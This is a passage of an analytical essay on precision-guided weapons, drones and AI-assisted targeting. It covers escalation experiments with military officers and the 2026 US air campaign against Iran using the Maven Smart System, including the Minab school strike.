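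Biddle's argument gives reason to doubt forecasts of an easy victory over another great power, because a great power can train its troops. It is less reassuring about ships, radar stations and aircraft on runways, which can't take cover the way infantry can.

Other critics worried that the weapons would work well enough to tempt their owners to use them. Metz and Kievit (1994), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War*, looked at terrorism, insurgency and other small conflicts, where they expected new technology to bring only modest gains. Opponents there could succeed without matching American weapons if they made intervention unacceptable to the American public. To explore the risks, Metz and Kievit wrote an imaginary history, set in 2010, in which pre-emptive attacks have become "quick, covert, usually successful, and politically acceptable". The United States has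 dropped most of its allies as a burden, and its enemies have begun to adapt. Metz and Kievit presented this as a possibility, and asked whether military innovation makes conflict more or less likely.

Their 1995 study gives reasons why the revolution could either stabilize or destabilize great-power relations. Precise weapons make force more "politically usable" because they kill fewer soldiers and bystanders. They thought this could strengthen deterrence, since leaders from Ho Chi Minh to Saddam Hussein had counted on domestic politics to restrain the United States. But a country's advantage is greatest just after a breakthrough, before others respond, so its leaders may be tempted to fight then, and its rivals may be tempted to strike before the gap widens. Foreign governments might also wonder why the only superpower was arming without an obvious enemy, and arm themselves in response.

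### How the forecasts turned out

In the early 1990s, many American analysts assumed that long-range precision strike would spread quickly, and the Pentagon's war games mostly featured an equally advanced opponent. Two decades later, Watts found that the United States still had a near-monopoly. He counts a strike as "long-range" only if it needs a network that finds and hits the target almost in real time, so a missile aimed at a building doesn't qualify, however far it flies.

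One reason for the delay is that few other countries needed such a network. The United States needed one because it fought on other continents, while Russia lacked the money and Britain and France were unwilling to pay. The other reason is that such a network is hard to build. If China fired a ballistic missile at an American aircraft carrier 1,000 nautical miles away, the missile would take about ten minutes to arrive. In that time a carrier moving at 30 knots could travel five nautical miles in any direction, which would put it anywhere in a circle of 79 square nautical miles. Something, probably a satellite, would have to keep updating the missile's aim. As of 2013 China had not tested its anti-ship missile against a moving ship at sea.

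Watts himself forecast in 2013 that short-range guided weapons would spread widely and rapidly over the next decade, and would eventually reach armed groups such as Hezbollah. His example was an American guidance kit, costing under $3,000, that screws into an ordinary artillery shell and cuts its CEP at 30 kilometres from 260 metres to 30 metres. The shell has a lethal radius of 50 metres, so by the formula used earlier, a 90% chance of a kill takes 90 unguided shells or two guided ones. The wars since 2022 have confirmed his forecast, with both sides having cheap, accurate weapons.

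The American lead therefore lasted longer than expected, but it gave the United States less of an advantage because opponents looked for ways around it. Krepinevich, who had helped start the debate, described the early signs in his 2003 essay *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In a large American exercise the year before, a minor adversary with coastal weapons had damaged or destroyed more than a dozen ships of a Navy battle group. China built missiles that could reach American bases, doubled the length of its tunnels for missile forces to about 5,000 kilometres, and planned to attack the networks on which American strikes depend.

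Metz and Kievit expected responses to come faster than in earlier revolutions. They were right about countermeasures but not about imitation. They were closer to right about war between equally advanced militaries, which they feared would become a bloody stalemate like the First World War, with weapons so accurate that "to turn on equipment would be to die". Much of the front in Ukraine has resembled this.

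The warning that a country might exploit its lead while it lasted came true only against weaker states. In the two decades after 1991, the United States attacked several smaller states but not Russia or China. Nuclear weapons are the most likely reason for this restraint, so it might not last if a technology seemed able to disarm a nuclear rival.

Forecasts of decisive victory look accurate for the battles but not for what followed. The table's figures for the guided share of American air munitions come from Krepinevich's essay and from Watts, and the two sources differ slightly for the two wars with Iraq.

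| War | Guided share | Immediate result | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 7–8% | Iraqi army driven from Kuwait in 43 days | Kuwait stayed independent |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | about 30% | Yugoslav forces left Kosovo after 78 days | They did not return |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | about 60% | Taliban government fell in about two months | Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 60–70% | Baghdad fell in three weeks | Years of insurgency |

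The guided share of munitions rose almost tenfold while the results became less durable, but the aims also changed. In 1991 and 1999 the United States and its allies wanted to force an army out of a territory, and precise bombing helped them do it. In Afghanistan and in Iraq in 2003 they wanted a new government to survive, which depended on policing, local politics and the patience of voters at home. A war between great powers over an island or a border would be more like the wars of 1991 and 1999. The failures in Afghanistan and Iraq are therefore a weak guide to whether China could take Taiwan, though they are a strong warning about occupations.

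Krepinevich doubted that even the quick victories in Afghanistan and Iraq proved there had been a revolution. He thought the Iraqi army of 2003, with its old tanks and no air support, might have lost to the German army of 1940. He also pointed out that in 1972 a small number of American advisers had used air power to help stop a North Vietnamese offensive, which was perhaps more impressive than the victory in Afghanistan because the enemy was stronger.

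The hope that precise conventional weapons would replace nuclear threats came true mainly for the side that had them. For the weaker side, these weapons lowered the threshold for nuclear use. In 2001 the Pentagon formally put non-nuclear strikes alongside nuclear ones in its strategic plans. But Watts reports that the leaders of Russia, Pakistan and North Korea came to see nuclear weapons as a way to make up for conventional weakness. Russian doctrine, as he describes it, allowed for a few low-yield nuclear strikes to end a conventional war that was going badly. NATO had been in the same position in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces.

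It is harder to judge whether the weapons deterred challengers, because there is no record of the wars that deterrence prevented. The Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević, the Taliban and Saddam Hussein all defied American demands despite the example of the 1991 Gulf War.

### What a forecaster of AI warfare might get wrong

A good demonstration can be mistaken for a working system. In 1991 the United States had the parts of a precision-strike network, but joining them took more than a decade. The staff savings credited to the Maven software also come from a demonstration. However, the reasons precision strike spread slowly apply less to AI. China and Russia now plan for war against capable opponents, so they have a need they once lacked. Software is also easier to copy than a stealth aircraft. But using targeting software well requires satellites, missile stocks and trained staff, which are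 not easier to copy, so the software will probably spread much faster than the ability to use it well.

A forecaster could also underrate how opponents adapt. O'Hanlon's objections concerned both speed and sensing. AI helps with speed, and it might have caught more of the Mogadishu mortars before their crews moved. It may also help tell a tank from a truck. But it can't recognise a launcher hidden in a cave, where no sensor has detected it, and an enemy who knows what the software looks for can use decoys.

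Militaries may be less likely to hold back from using autonomous weapons than they were. The US Air Force developed a small missile that could search up to 100 square kilometres and choose its own target, but declined to produce it because no human would have overseen the attack. But in Ukraine, jamming has already pushed drone makers to let software control the last stretch of the flight.

Finally, faster targeting uses up weapons faster. By the ninth week of the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan, American forces had used about half of their 10,000 JDAM kits, or roughly 80 a day, against an enemy with almost no air defences. They avoided running out because a production line was already open, and output rose from 750 kits a month to 2,000 within about a year. If AI had let them strike ten times as many targets a day, the entire stock would have lasted less than two weeks. More expensive weapons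 would run out sooner, and Watts suspected that even China would struggle to replace the 40 or 50 medium-range missiles it might fire in a single day. The risk of running out may make a government that expects a long war more cautious, but it gives one that thinks it can win within two weeks a reason to start early and fire everything.

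## Do precise and unmanned weapons make force more frequent?

In the 1990s American presidents could punish an enemy from hundreds of miles away without risking a pilot, and Bill Clinton did so repeatedly. In June 1993 the US Navy fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters over an alleged plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. American ships and bombers fired 44 cruise missiles at Iraqi air defences in 1996, and the Navy fired about 75 at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan in August 1998. That December American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days without losing anyone.

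On the first night of NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, Clinton said he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. NATO bombed for 78 days and lost nobody to enemy fire. After 2001, armed drones made it possible to keep up such attacks for years. The CIA carried out its first drone strike in Yemen in 2002, and more than 400 followed in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, although the United States was not at war with either country.

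The bombing of Libya in 2011 is the clearest sign that low risk to the attacker can remove a restraint on using force. American law gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not approved. The Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because American forces faced little danger.

Presidents also launched limited strikes that put crews in danger. In 1986 Ronald Reagan sent crewed jets to bomb Libya and lost two airmen. Murray (2007), in *The Moral and Ethical Implications of Precision-Guided Munitions*, groups that raid with the December 1998 bombing of Iraq as limited actions that relied on guided weapons. Examples alone can't establish that force became more frequent.

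### Counting American interventions

Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, count almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half date from 1950 or later, and more than a quarter came after the Cold War. Those shares imply a rise of roughly a third, from about 2.5 interventions a year between 1950 and 1989 to at least 3.3 a year between 1990 and 2019.

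An earlier count from the same project makes the rise look much steeper. The Military Intervention Project's *MIP Research* page gives over 500 interventions up to 2017. More than a third of them came after 1999, or about nine a year, compared with fewer than three a year in the previous half-century. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. Similarly, Schubert's *Other Than War* examined almost 300 American deployments between 1989 and 2001 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When he grouped related operations together, they were fewer and less scattered than they had seemed.

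Counts of interventions are also a poor measure of how often governments use low-cost force. A dataset may count a hundred drone strikes in one country as one intervention and a warship sent as a warning as another. The kind of force used is more informative. Kushi and Toft found that displays and threats of force, common in earlier eras, have been absent since the attacks of September 2001, according to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022). The United States instead engaged in 30 interventions involving the use of force or war. Slantchev's argument about the cost of threats would predict this shift if strikes had become cheaper and mobilisation had not. But the shift would also occur if the targets were mostly armed groups such as al-Qaeda, which naval displays do little to deter.

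### Precise weapons or the loss of a rival

The Soviet Union collapsed in the same year that the United States first used guided weapons on a large scale. Bombing a Soviet ally in 1975 would have risked a confrontation with Moscow, a risk that was gone by the time the United States bombed Iraq in 1998. The more frequent use of force after 1990 could therefore result from better weapons, the Soviet collapse, or both.

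Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, favour the loss of the rival as the explanation for more frequent intervention. They found a significant rise after 1990 in the intervention data, using statistical models that allow for the influence of earlier interventions. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* had already challenged the common view that a world with one great power is peaceful, noting that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Neither finding rules out a role for the weapons, since a rise around 1990 fits both explanations.

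American laser-guided bombs worked in 1972 and cruise missiles entered service in the 1980s, but frequent strikes began only after the Soviet Union collapsed. This suggests that precise weapons were not enough by themselves. Throughout the decade after 1991, the United States had no comparable rival, while the guided share of its bombs rose from 8% to about 60%. A steady rise in limited strikes over that decade would therefore point to the weapons as a cause. Armed drones are a less useful test because their arrival after 2001 coincided with the war on al-Qaeda.

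The best comparison would be with countries that acquired precise or unmanned weapons while they still faced the same main rivals, as Iran did. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but rarely violated Pakistan's airspace with them. As its drone fleet grew during the 2010s, it began sending drones across the border, including several times in 2017. Nothing like the Soviet collapse had happened between Iran and Pakistan, so the drones are a more natural explanation, though a handful of flights is weak evidence.

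China's rise offers a second test. Toft and Kushi (2023) suggest in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force* that this rise could constrain American interventions. If the United States used force often in the 1990s because it had no strong rival, it should use force less often as China grows stronger, even though drones keep getting cheaper. The American air war against Iran in 2026 is only weak evidence against this explanation, because China has not protected its partners as the Soviet Union did.

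### Would officers launch with a drone what they would not launch with a pilot?

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher can vary the weapon while keeping the rival the same. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, did this with 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges. In his scenario, a hostile state had begun to develop chemical weapons, and the United States planned to destroy the factory. One group read that the attack would use special forces, another crewed bombers, and a third drones. He told all three groups that there was a 50% chance that the enemy would attack the American force and a "moderate" chance of success.

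In the drone group, 17 of 27 officers would have launched the mission, compared with 8 of 26 in the bomber group and 2 of 25 in the special forces group. A third of the drone group cited the low risk to Americans to explain their choice. The groups are small, so the true share who would launch with drones could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%.

When he put the same question to 303 members of the public, the weapon made no significant difference to their answers. Many of them simply wanted someone to stop the chemical weapons. He then asked a new sample of 1,609 Americans how much they approved of the government's plan, and varied the odds of success as well as the weapon.

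| Who carries out the attack | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approving, success unlikely | Public approving, success likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 63% | 57% | 40% | 77% |

Replacing ground troops with drones raised public approval of using force by about 24 points. Changing success from unlikely to likely raised it by 37 to 41 points, whether troops or drones were used. The public preferred ground troops who would probably succeed to drones that would probably fail. If accuracy makes missions more likely to succeed, it may therefore do more than removing the crew to make force acceptable to voters.

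Lin-Greenberg also watched seven teams of military players plan a surveillance flight near a hostile border. Six chose a drone alone, and the seventh paired one with a crewed plane. The players had to send an aircraft, so the game measured which type they preferred, not whether drones would lead them to fly more missions. The officers' survey is better evidence that drones lower the threshold for force.

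### What happens when somebody shoots

Most arguments about weapons that make force easier to use consider only the decision to use it, but Lin-Greenberg also considered what happens next. He expected drones to make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate, because a government would retaliate less for losing a drone than for losing a pilot.

To test this, he had the same 78 officers respond to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. They could do nothing, protest, impose sanctions, stage a show of force or bomb the missile site responsible.

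| Loss in the scenario | Officers choosing air strikes | Officers choosing air strikes or a show of force |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 12 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 5 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 6 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Drone | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 |

A pilot's death made a large difference to how officers responded. But even when the pilot survived, they responded more strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, so Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers treat drones as a different kind of object. The difference in support for air strikes between those two cases was only one or two officers, but a later survey of 158 officers found the same overall pattern. A public sample of 1,609 also showed it, with 15 to 17% wanting strikes after a pilot was rescued and 6 to 10% after a drone was lost.

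*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) reports a wargame in which 28 players, all with military experience, formed seven teams that advised a senior commander during a crisis between two invented countries. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after the hostile country shot down an American surveillance plane. For four teams, the plane was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed plane, and all four people aboard died.

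All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft made no difference, random assignment would produce this split only once in 35 times. The players' reasoning was also consistent with this result. "The gloves are off," said a colonel whose team had lost a crew, while a player on another team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

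The restraint was not automatic. One of the drone teams had agreed to destroy the missile launcher before it settled for a show of force, and several players worried that ignoring the loss would invite attacks on crewed aircraft.

But people shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. In another of his surveys, an unresponsive attack aircraft approached a base. If it was a drone, 20 of 39 officers would have shot it down, compared with 4 of 39 if it was a crewed jet. The descriptions were otherwise the same, but officers were more inclined to see hostile intent in the drone, and one suggested that the jet's pilot might be having radio problems. Among the public, 36% would have shot down the drone and 9% the jet.

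### Lost aircraft in real crises

Turkish forces downed a Russian drone in October 2015 after it crossed Turkey's border. Moscow denied that the drone was its own and did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and the pilot died. This time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy, sent a warship with air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions.

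The two incidents are unusually similar, as they involved the same two countries and the same border and happened only a month apart. But they differed in more than the pilot's death. The jet was worth far more than the drone, and Russia couldn't plausibly deny that it was Russian. A second loss in a few weeks might also have angered Moscow whatever Turkey had hit. Russia did not attack Turkey itself, a NATO member, even after the pilot's death.

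A drone's price seems to matter less than its lack of a crew. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off and said they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters. The United States responded with a cyberattack that damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. The incident supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, although the United States came within minutes of striking Iran.

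The most direct test between great powers came over the Black Sea in March 2023. Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone in international airspace, and one of them struck its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring it down. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, released the video and continued its drone flights. Six months earlier, a Russian fighter had released a missile near a British surveillance plane that can carry about 30 people. Britain resumed its surveillance flights with fighter escorts, a more expensive and dangerous precaution than anyone takes for a drone.

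The cases can't show that having a crew aboard would have led to war. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large naval force to the area but never struck. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until an American letter of regret ended the dispute. So leaders facing a nuclear power, or a country with a nuclear ally, have held back even after losing people. The wargame teams launched strikes after all three of their crewed losses, which made them readier to retaliate than Nixon, who had lost many more Americans. If real leaders are this cautious anyway, drones prevent less escalation than the wargames suggest.

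### More frequent and less escalatory, added together

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) extends this argument to book length, concluding that drones make conflict more frequent but each operation less likely to grow into a wider war. In a review, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University objects that Lin-Greenberg never judges whether these two effects together increase or reduce violence overall. Alnajar adds that the book's evidence covers single incidents, while its policy advice concerns whole conflicts. He also notes that Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones narrow the bargaining range, but leaves this out of the caveats when suggesting that limits on drone exports be reconsidered.

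The officers' answers give a rough estimate if they are treated as the rates at which a government would act. The government would launch a mission 31% of the time if it had bombers and 63% if it had drones. If the aircraft were lost, it would retaliate with air strikes 57% of the time when a pilot had died and 21% when it had lost only a drone. If the enemy were equally likely to shoot down either aircraft, drones would lead to about a quarter fewer retaliatory strikes, because the lower rate of retaliation would outweigh the extra missions.

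But the enemy is not equally likely to shoot. With the officers' figures of 10% for crewed aircraft and 51% for drones, the chance that a crisis leads to a mission, a shootdown and a reprisal is

0.31 × 0.10 × 0.57 ≈ 1.8% with bombers

0.63 × 0.51 × 0.21 ≈ 6.7% with drones

Drones now produce almost four times as many reprisals as crewed aircraft. The two produce equal numbers when the enemy is about a third more likely to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft.

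These percentages come from three different scenarios, and American officers stand in for the enemy who decides whether to shoot, so the calculation is not a forecast. It also treats all reprisals as alike, although a strike after a pilot's death may be driven by more anger and be harder to stop. Whether drones reduce escalation overall depends as much on how readily rivals shoot at them as on the lower rate of retaliation per incident, and that readiness could change as governments get used to drones and write rules for intercepting them.

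MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These extra steps let a government act without killing anyone. They also make the first step easier to take, and a government that has taken several may find itself closer to a serious fight than it intended.

### Drones alongside soldiers, and drones that kill

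Lin-Greenberg limits his theory to drones that replace crewed aircraft, which excludes much of the recent fighting. In 2020, Azerbaijan reopened a frozen conflict with Armenia, using drones to clear the way for artillery and infantry, and retook land it had lost in the 1990s. Thousands of soldiers died in six weeks. In Ukraine, drones also fly alongside armies that are losing people in large numbers, so neither side has reason to treat the loss of a drone as a separate incident or to de-escalate because of it.

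He names other limits as well. Repeated losses could wear down a government's patience, especially if it has few drones. His players faced no consequences for a bad decision, and politicians, who usually decide on reprisals, may care more than officers about how voters will react. The systematic case studies in his book stop in May 2022 and leave out most of Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities and Iran's launch of more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024. The participants in the games and surveys were American. The experiments would be worth repeating with Chinese or Russian officers, though it's hard to see how an outside researcher could do that.

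The largest limit of the wargames is that the drones players lost were unarmed surveillance aircraft. The main finding, restraint after the loss of a machine, does not carry over to drone attacks that kill people. A drone spares its owner's crew, but it can still cause deaths on the other side. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia flew a drone into an American base in Jordan and killed three soldiers. The United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

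An incident that begins with a drone can also quickly involve people. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed its border and sent crewed jets to bomb the drone's control station in Syria. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets. Both crew members survived, but Israel reportedly then destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. A government that sees a drone flight as a low-risk way to test a rival may underestimate the rival's response.

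## The AI-assisted air war against Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest test of AI-assisted precision strikes so far. By the ceasefire on 8 April, American forces had struck about 13,000 targets, and the opening attacks had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But the Iranian government survived and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas.

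### What the Maven Smart System did

The main software behind the campaign was the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning program that Palantir makes for the Pentagon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how it worked, relying largely on a wartime talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Previously, commanders had consulted eight or nine separate systems. Commanders could ask Maven for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, the program suggested which unit should attack, from which direction and with which weapon, and a commander could select the strike by clicking on a screen. Afterwards, Maven could process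 the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Since late 2024 the system has included Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. According to The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026), Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them.

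Officially, human officers reviewed every target before anyone ordered a strike. Stanley gave no figure for how often officers rejected the software's proposals, which would be the best measure of that review. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become a formality because people trust the machine.

According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, classified use of the system rose by 89% in a month, and on one day users used about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. That is roughly what 80,000 programmers who rely heavily on AI would use. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what its staff did with the system, so the figures don't show whether targeting improved.

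The public data on Maven's accuracy predate the war. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 showing that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, but the gap helps explain why human review matters.

### One target every four minutes

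The pace was highest on the first day.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | about 480 |
| First 12 days | about 5,500 | about 460 |
| All 38 days of bombing | about 13,000 | about 342 |

An average of 342 targets a day is about one every four minutes. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026), John Arquilla infers from a rate of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks that each target got just under three minutes of analysis.

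That would be right only if a single team reviewed the targets one after another. Many teams work in parallel, so the time spent on each target equals the interval between strikes multiplied by the number of targets under review. Each target gets about two hours if 30 are under review and 14 hours if 200 are. Planners had also prepared some targets long before the war.

The human attention each target gets depends on the number of staff. If 20 people, the size of the army corps's team in CSET's account, each worked 12 hours a day on 342 targets a day, they could give each target 42 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, as in 2003, each target could get 70 hours. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many people reviewed targets for Epic Fury, but cutting staff while raising the pace would leave very little time for checking.

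### The school in Minab

Late in the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The staff had just announced that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents hadn't yet arrived to collect their children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Evidence from the site suggests they were American Tomahawk cruise missiles.

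Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, and several American accounts give totals of 170 or more. On 9 April the local prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children. These two careful counts nearly agree, so the higher numbers probably come from the confusion of the first days.

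Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible. Officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The school and the base had once shared a compound, but according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A separate surveillance tool had detected the change, but the finding never reached the targeting database. The Decoder reports that the military also missed an analyst's 2019 note identifying the building as a school.

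The database did warn users that some of its information was old. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to supply targets at the start of the war. An independent investigator submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon still had not released them by October. It planned to wait until after November's congressional elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

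The evidence so far suggests that Claude was not to blame for the school strike, though many people blamed it, partly because the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. Klare is less certain, because by one account the school was on a list that AI had generated and nobody had properly checked.

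Even without AI, old data could have put the school on the list, and the decision to ignore the warnings could have kept it there. The American military also made fatal mistakes before it had these tools. In August 2021, for example, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target.

But AI may have contributed indirectly. Software that can process a thousand targets a day gives commanders a reason to want that many, while the people who check the data can't work any faster than before. The attackers are still responsible for the rush, because they chose the date and could have waited. AI could also have helped prevent the mistake by automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging the school for a person to check. The missiles seem to have gone exactly where their operators aimed them, a weakness of precise weapons that Washburn's treatment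 of shared errors predicts.

### Did the war look cheap?

The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the clearest reason to think US leaders expected an easy war in 2026. During a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on two Iranian nuclear sites, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third. The United States lost no aircraft. Iran gave warning before it retaliated with missiles against an American base in Qatar, and the attack killed nobody. A ceasefire followed within two days.

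President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, assessed that they had not, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Trump could therefore have concluded that bombing Iran had almost no consequences for the United States, or that one raid had not been enough. Either conclusion would have made a second, larger attack more attractive.

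Some in Washington had long expected a quick victory. The Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* criticises a January 2020 column in which David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argued that a war with Iran could be "sharp and short". In January 2026 American forces had also captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single raid. But Deptula was not in government, and neither his column nor the raid shows what toll Trump's advisers told him to expect.

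The war may also have been preventive, meaning that the United States attacked because it expected Iran to be stronger later. If American leaders thought Iran would rebuild its nuclear programme, they had a reason to attack even if the war would be difficult. Iran was also unusually weak, because Israel had destroyed much of its air defence in 2024 and 2025. Those losses made an attack easier regardless of American software. Israel's willingness to fight alongside the United States mattered too.

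Trump's behaviour since April is some evidence that cost matters to him. He called off strikes in June and again in August, which Xinhua's *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (2026) describes as part of a pattern of threatening and then pulling back. The Stimson Center calls the war an expensive escapade for the United States but existential for Iran. If the expense made Trump hesitate, he might not have started the war had he foreseen it. He may also have cancelled the strikes to help the talks.

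If the June 2025 strikes persuaded American leaders that war would bring few losses, those leaders were wrong. Iran could hold back then because the United States attacked only three sites and stopped. In 2026 the attack killed Iran's leader on the first day, so the government had little left to gain from restraint. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft.

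### What the bombing achieved

Trump demanded "unconditional surrender" in March. The results were mixed even on narrower aims.

| Aim | Result during the war | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Break the leadership | Khamenei killed | Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him and the government stayed in power |
| End the nuclear threat | More strikes on Iranian military industry | Uranium stockpile still in dispute |
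| Destroy Iran's missiles | Thousands of military targets hit | About 70% of the stockpile left in May, by one US intelligence estimate |
| Protect Gulf shipping | Iranian navy a top target | Hormuz still disrupted |

AI probably helped most with the first aim. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, said in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that the speed and volume of the opening strikes would have been impossible or almost impossible without it. He was an outside observer speaking three days into the war. Still, the speed of the attack did not determine what Iran would do once Khamenei was dead.

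The missile estimate comes from a New York Times report that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) summarises. The report also says that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. The White House disagreed and repeated Trump's claim that Iran's military had been "crushed".

Bombing can't easily reopen the strait, because Iran needs only a small chance of hitting a ship to keep most ships away. Suppose a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million. If strikes on Iranian launchers cut the chance of losing the ship from 10% to 1% per trip, the owner's expected loss is still $2 million. Reuters found that some ships were paying Iran $150,000 or more for safe passage. At $150,000, paying Iran is cheaper unless the risk falls below about one in 1,300. Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly argues that Iran's strategy depends less on its military capacity than on keeping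 the threat credible.

Iran thus found a way to harm its attackers in return, as Gartzke predicted opponents would, although mainly by threatening trade. The April ceasefire didn't settle the dispute, and after more than 13,000 strikes the United States still had to bargain over Iran's highly enriched uranium. In June the two governments signed an interim deal under which Iran would dilute the uranium, and the United States immediately waived sanctions on Iranian oil. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) calls the waiver a major concession.

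The deal collapsed in July, when American strikes resumed and Iran again attacked US allies in the region. Iran then resumed its blockade of the strait, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Talks were frozen by mid-November, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026). At the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's top security council, called the American blockade an act of war and threatened American-owned AI data centres in the Gulf (Global Rift, *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It*, 2026).

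### Did AI-aided air power fail?

Arquilla argues that it did. In his view, the US Air Force has spent 80 years trying to win wars by bombing enemy homelands and has rarely succeeded. He cites Korea, Vietnam and the later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and says that AI has only sped up the same mistake. He also disputes that the campaign was precise, noting that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the weeks after Minab. He would rather use AI to help troops and ships in battle, as Ukraine does with drones that finish their attacks without a pilot.

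The Pentagon gives almost the opposite account. It lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. A Pentagon spokesperson called the operation a "historic accomplishment", and the White House described all the targets as legitimate. Admiral Cooper said AI let his officers decide faster than Iran could react. Stanley argued that people and machines checking each other would make fewer mistakes than either alone.

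Both accounts can be largely right, because the Pentagon counts what its forces hit, while Arquilla asks whether Iran gave in. Maven can rank radar stations by their military importance, but nobody has data that could teach it which losses would make a government surrender. The failure Arquilla describes was therefore mostly strategic. Neither that failure nor his figure of three minutes per target shows that the software found targets badly.

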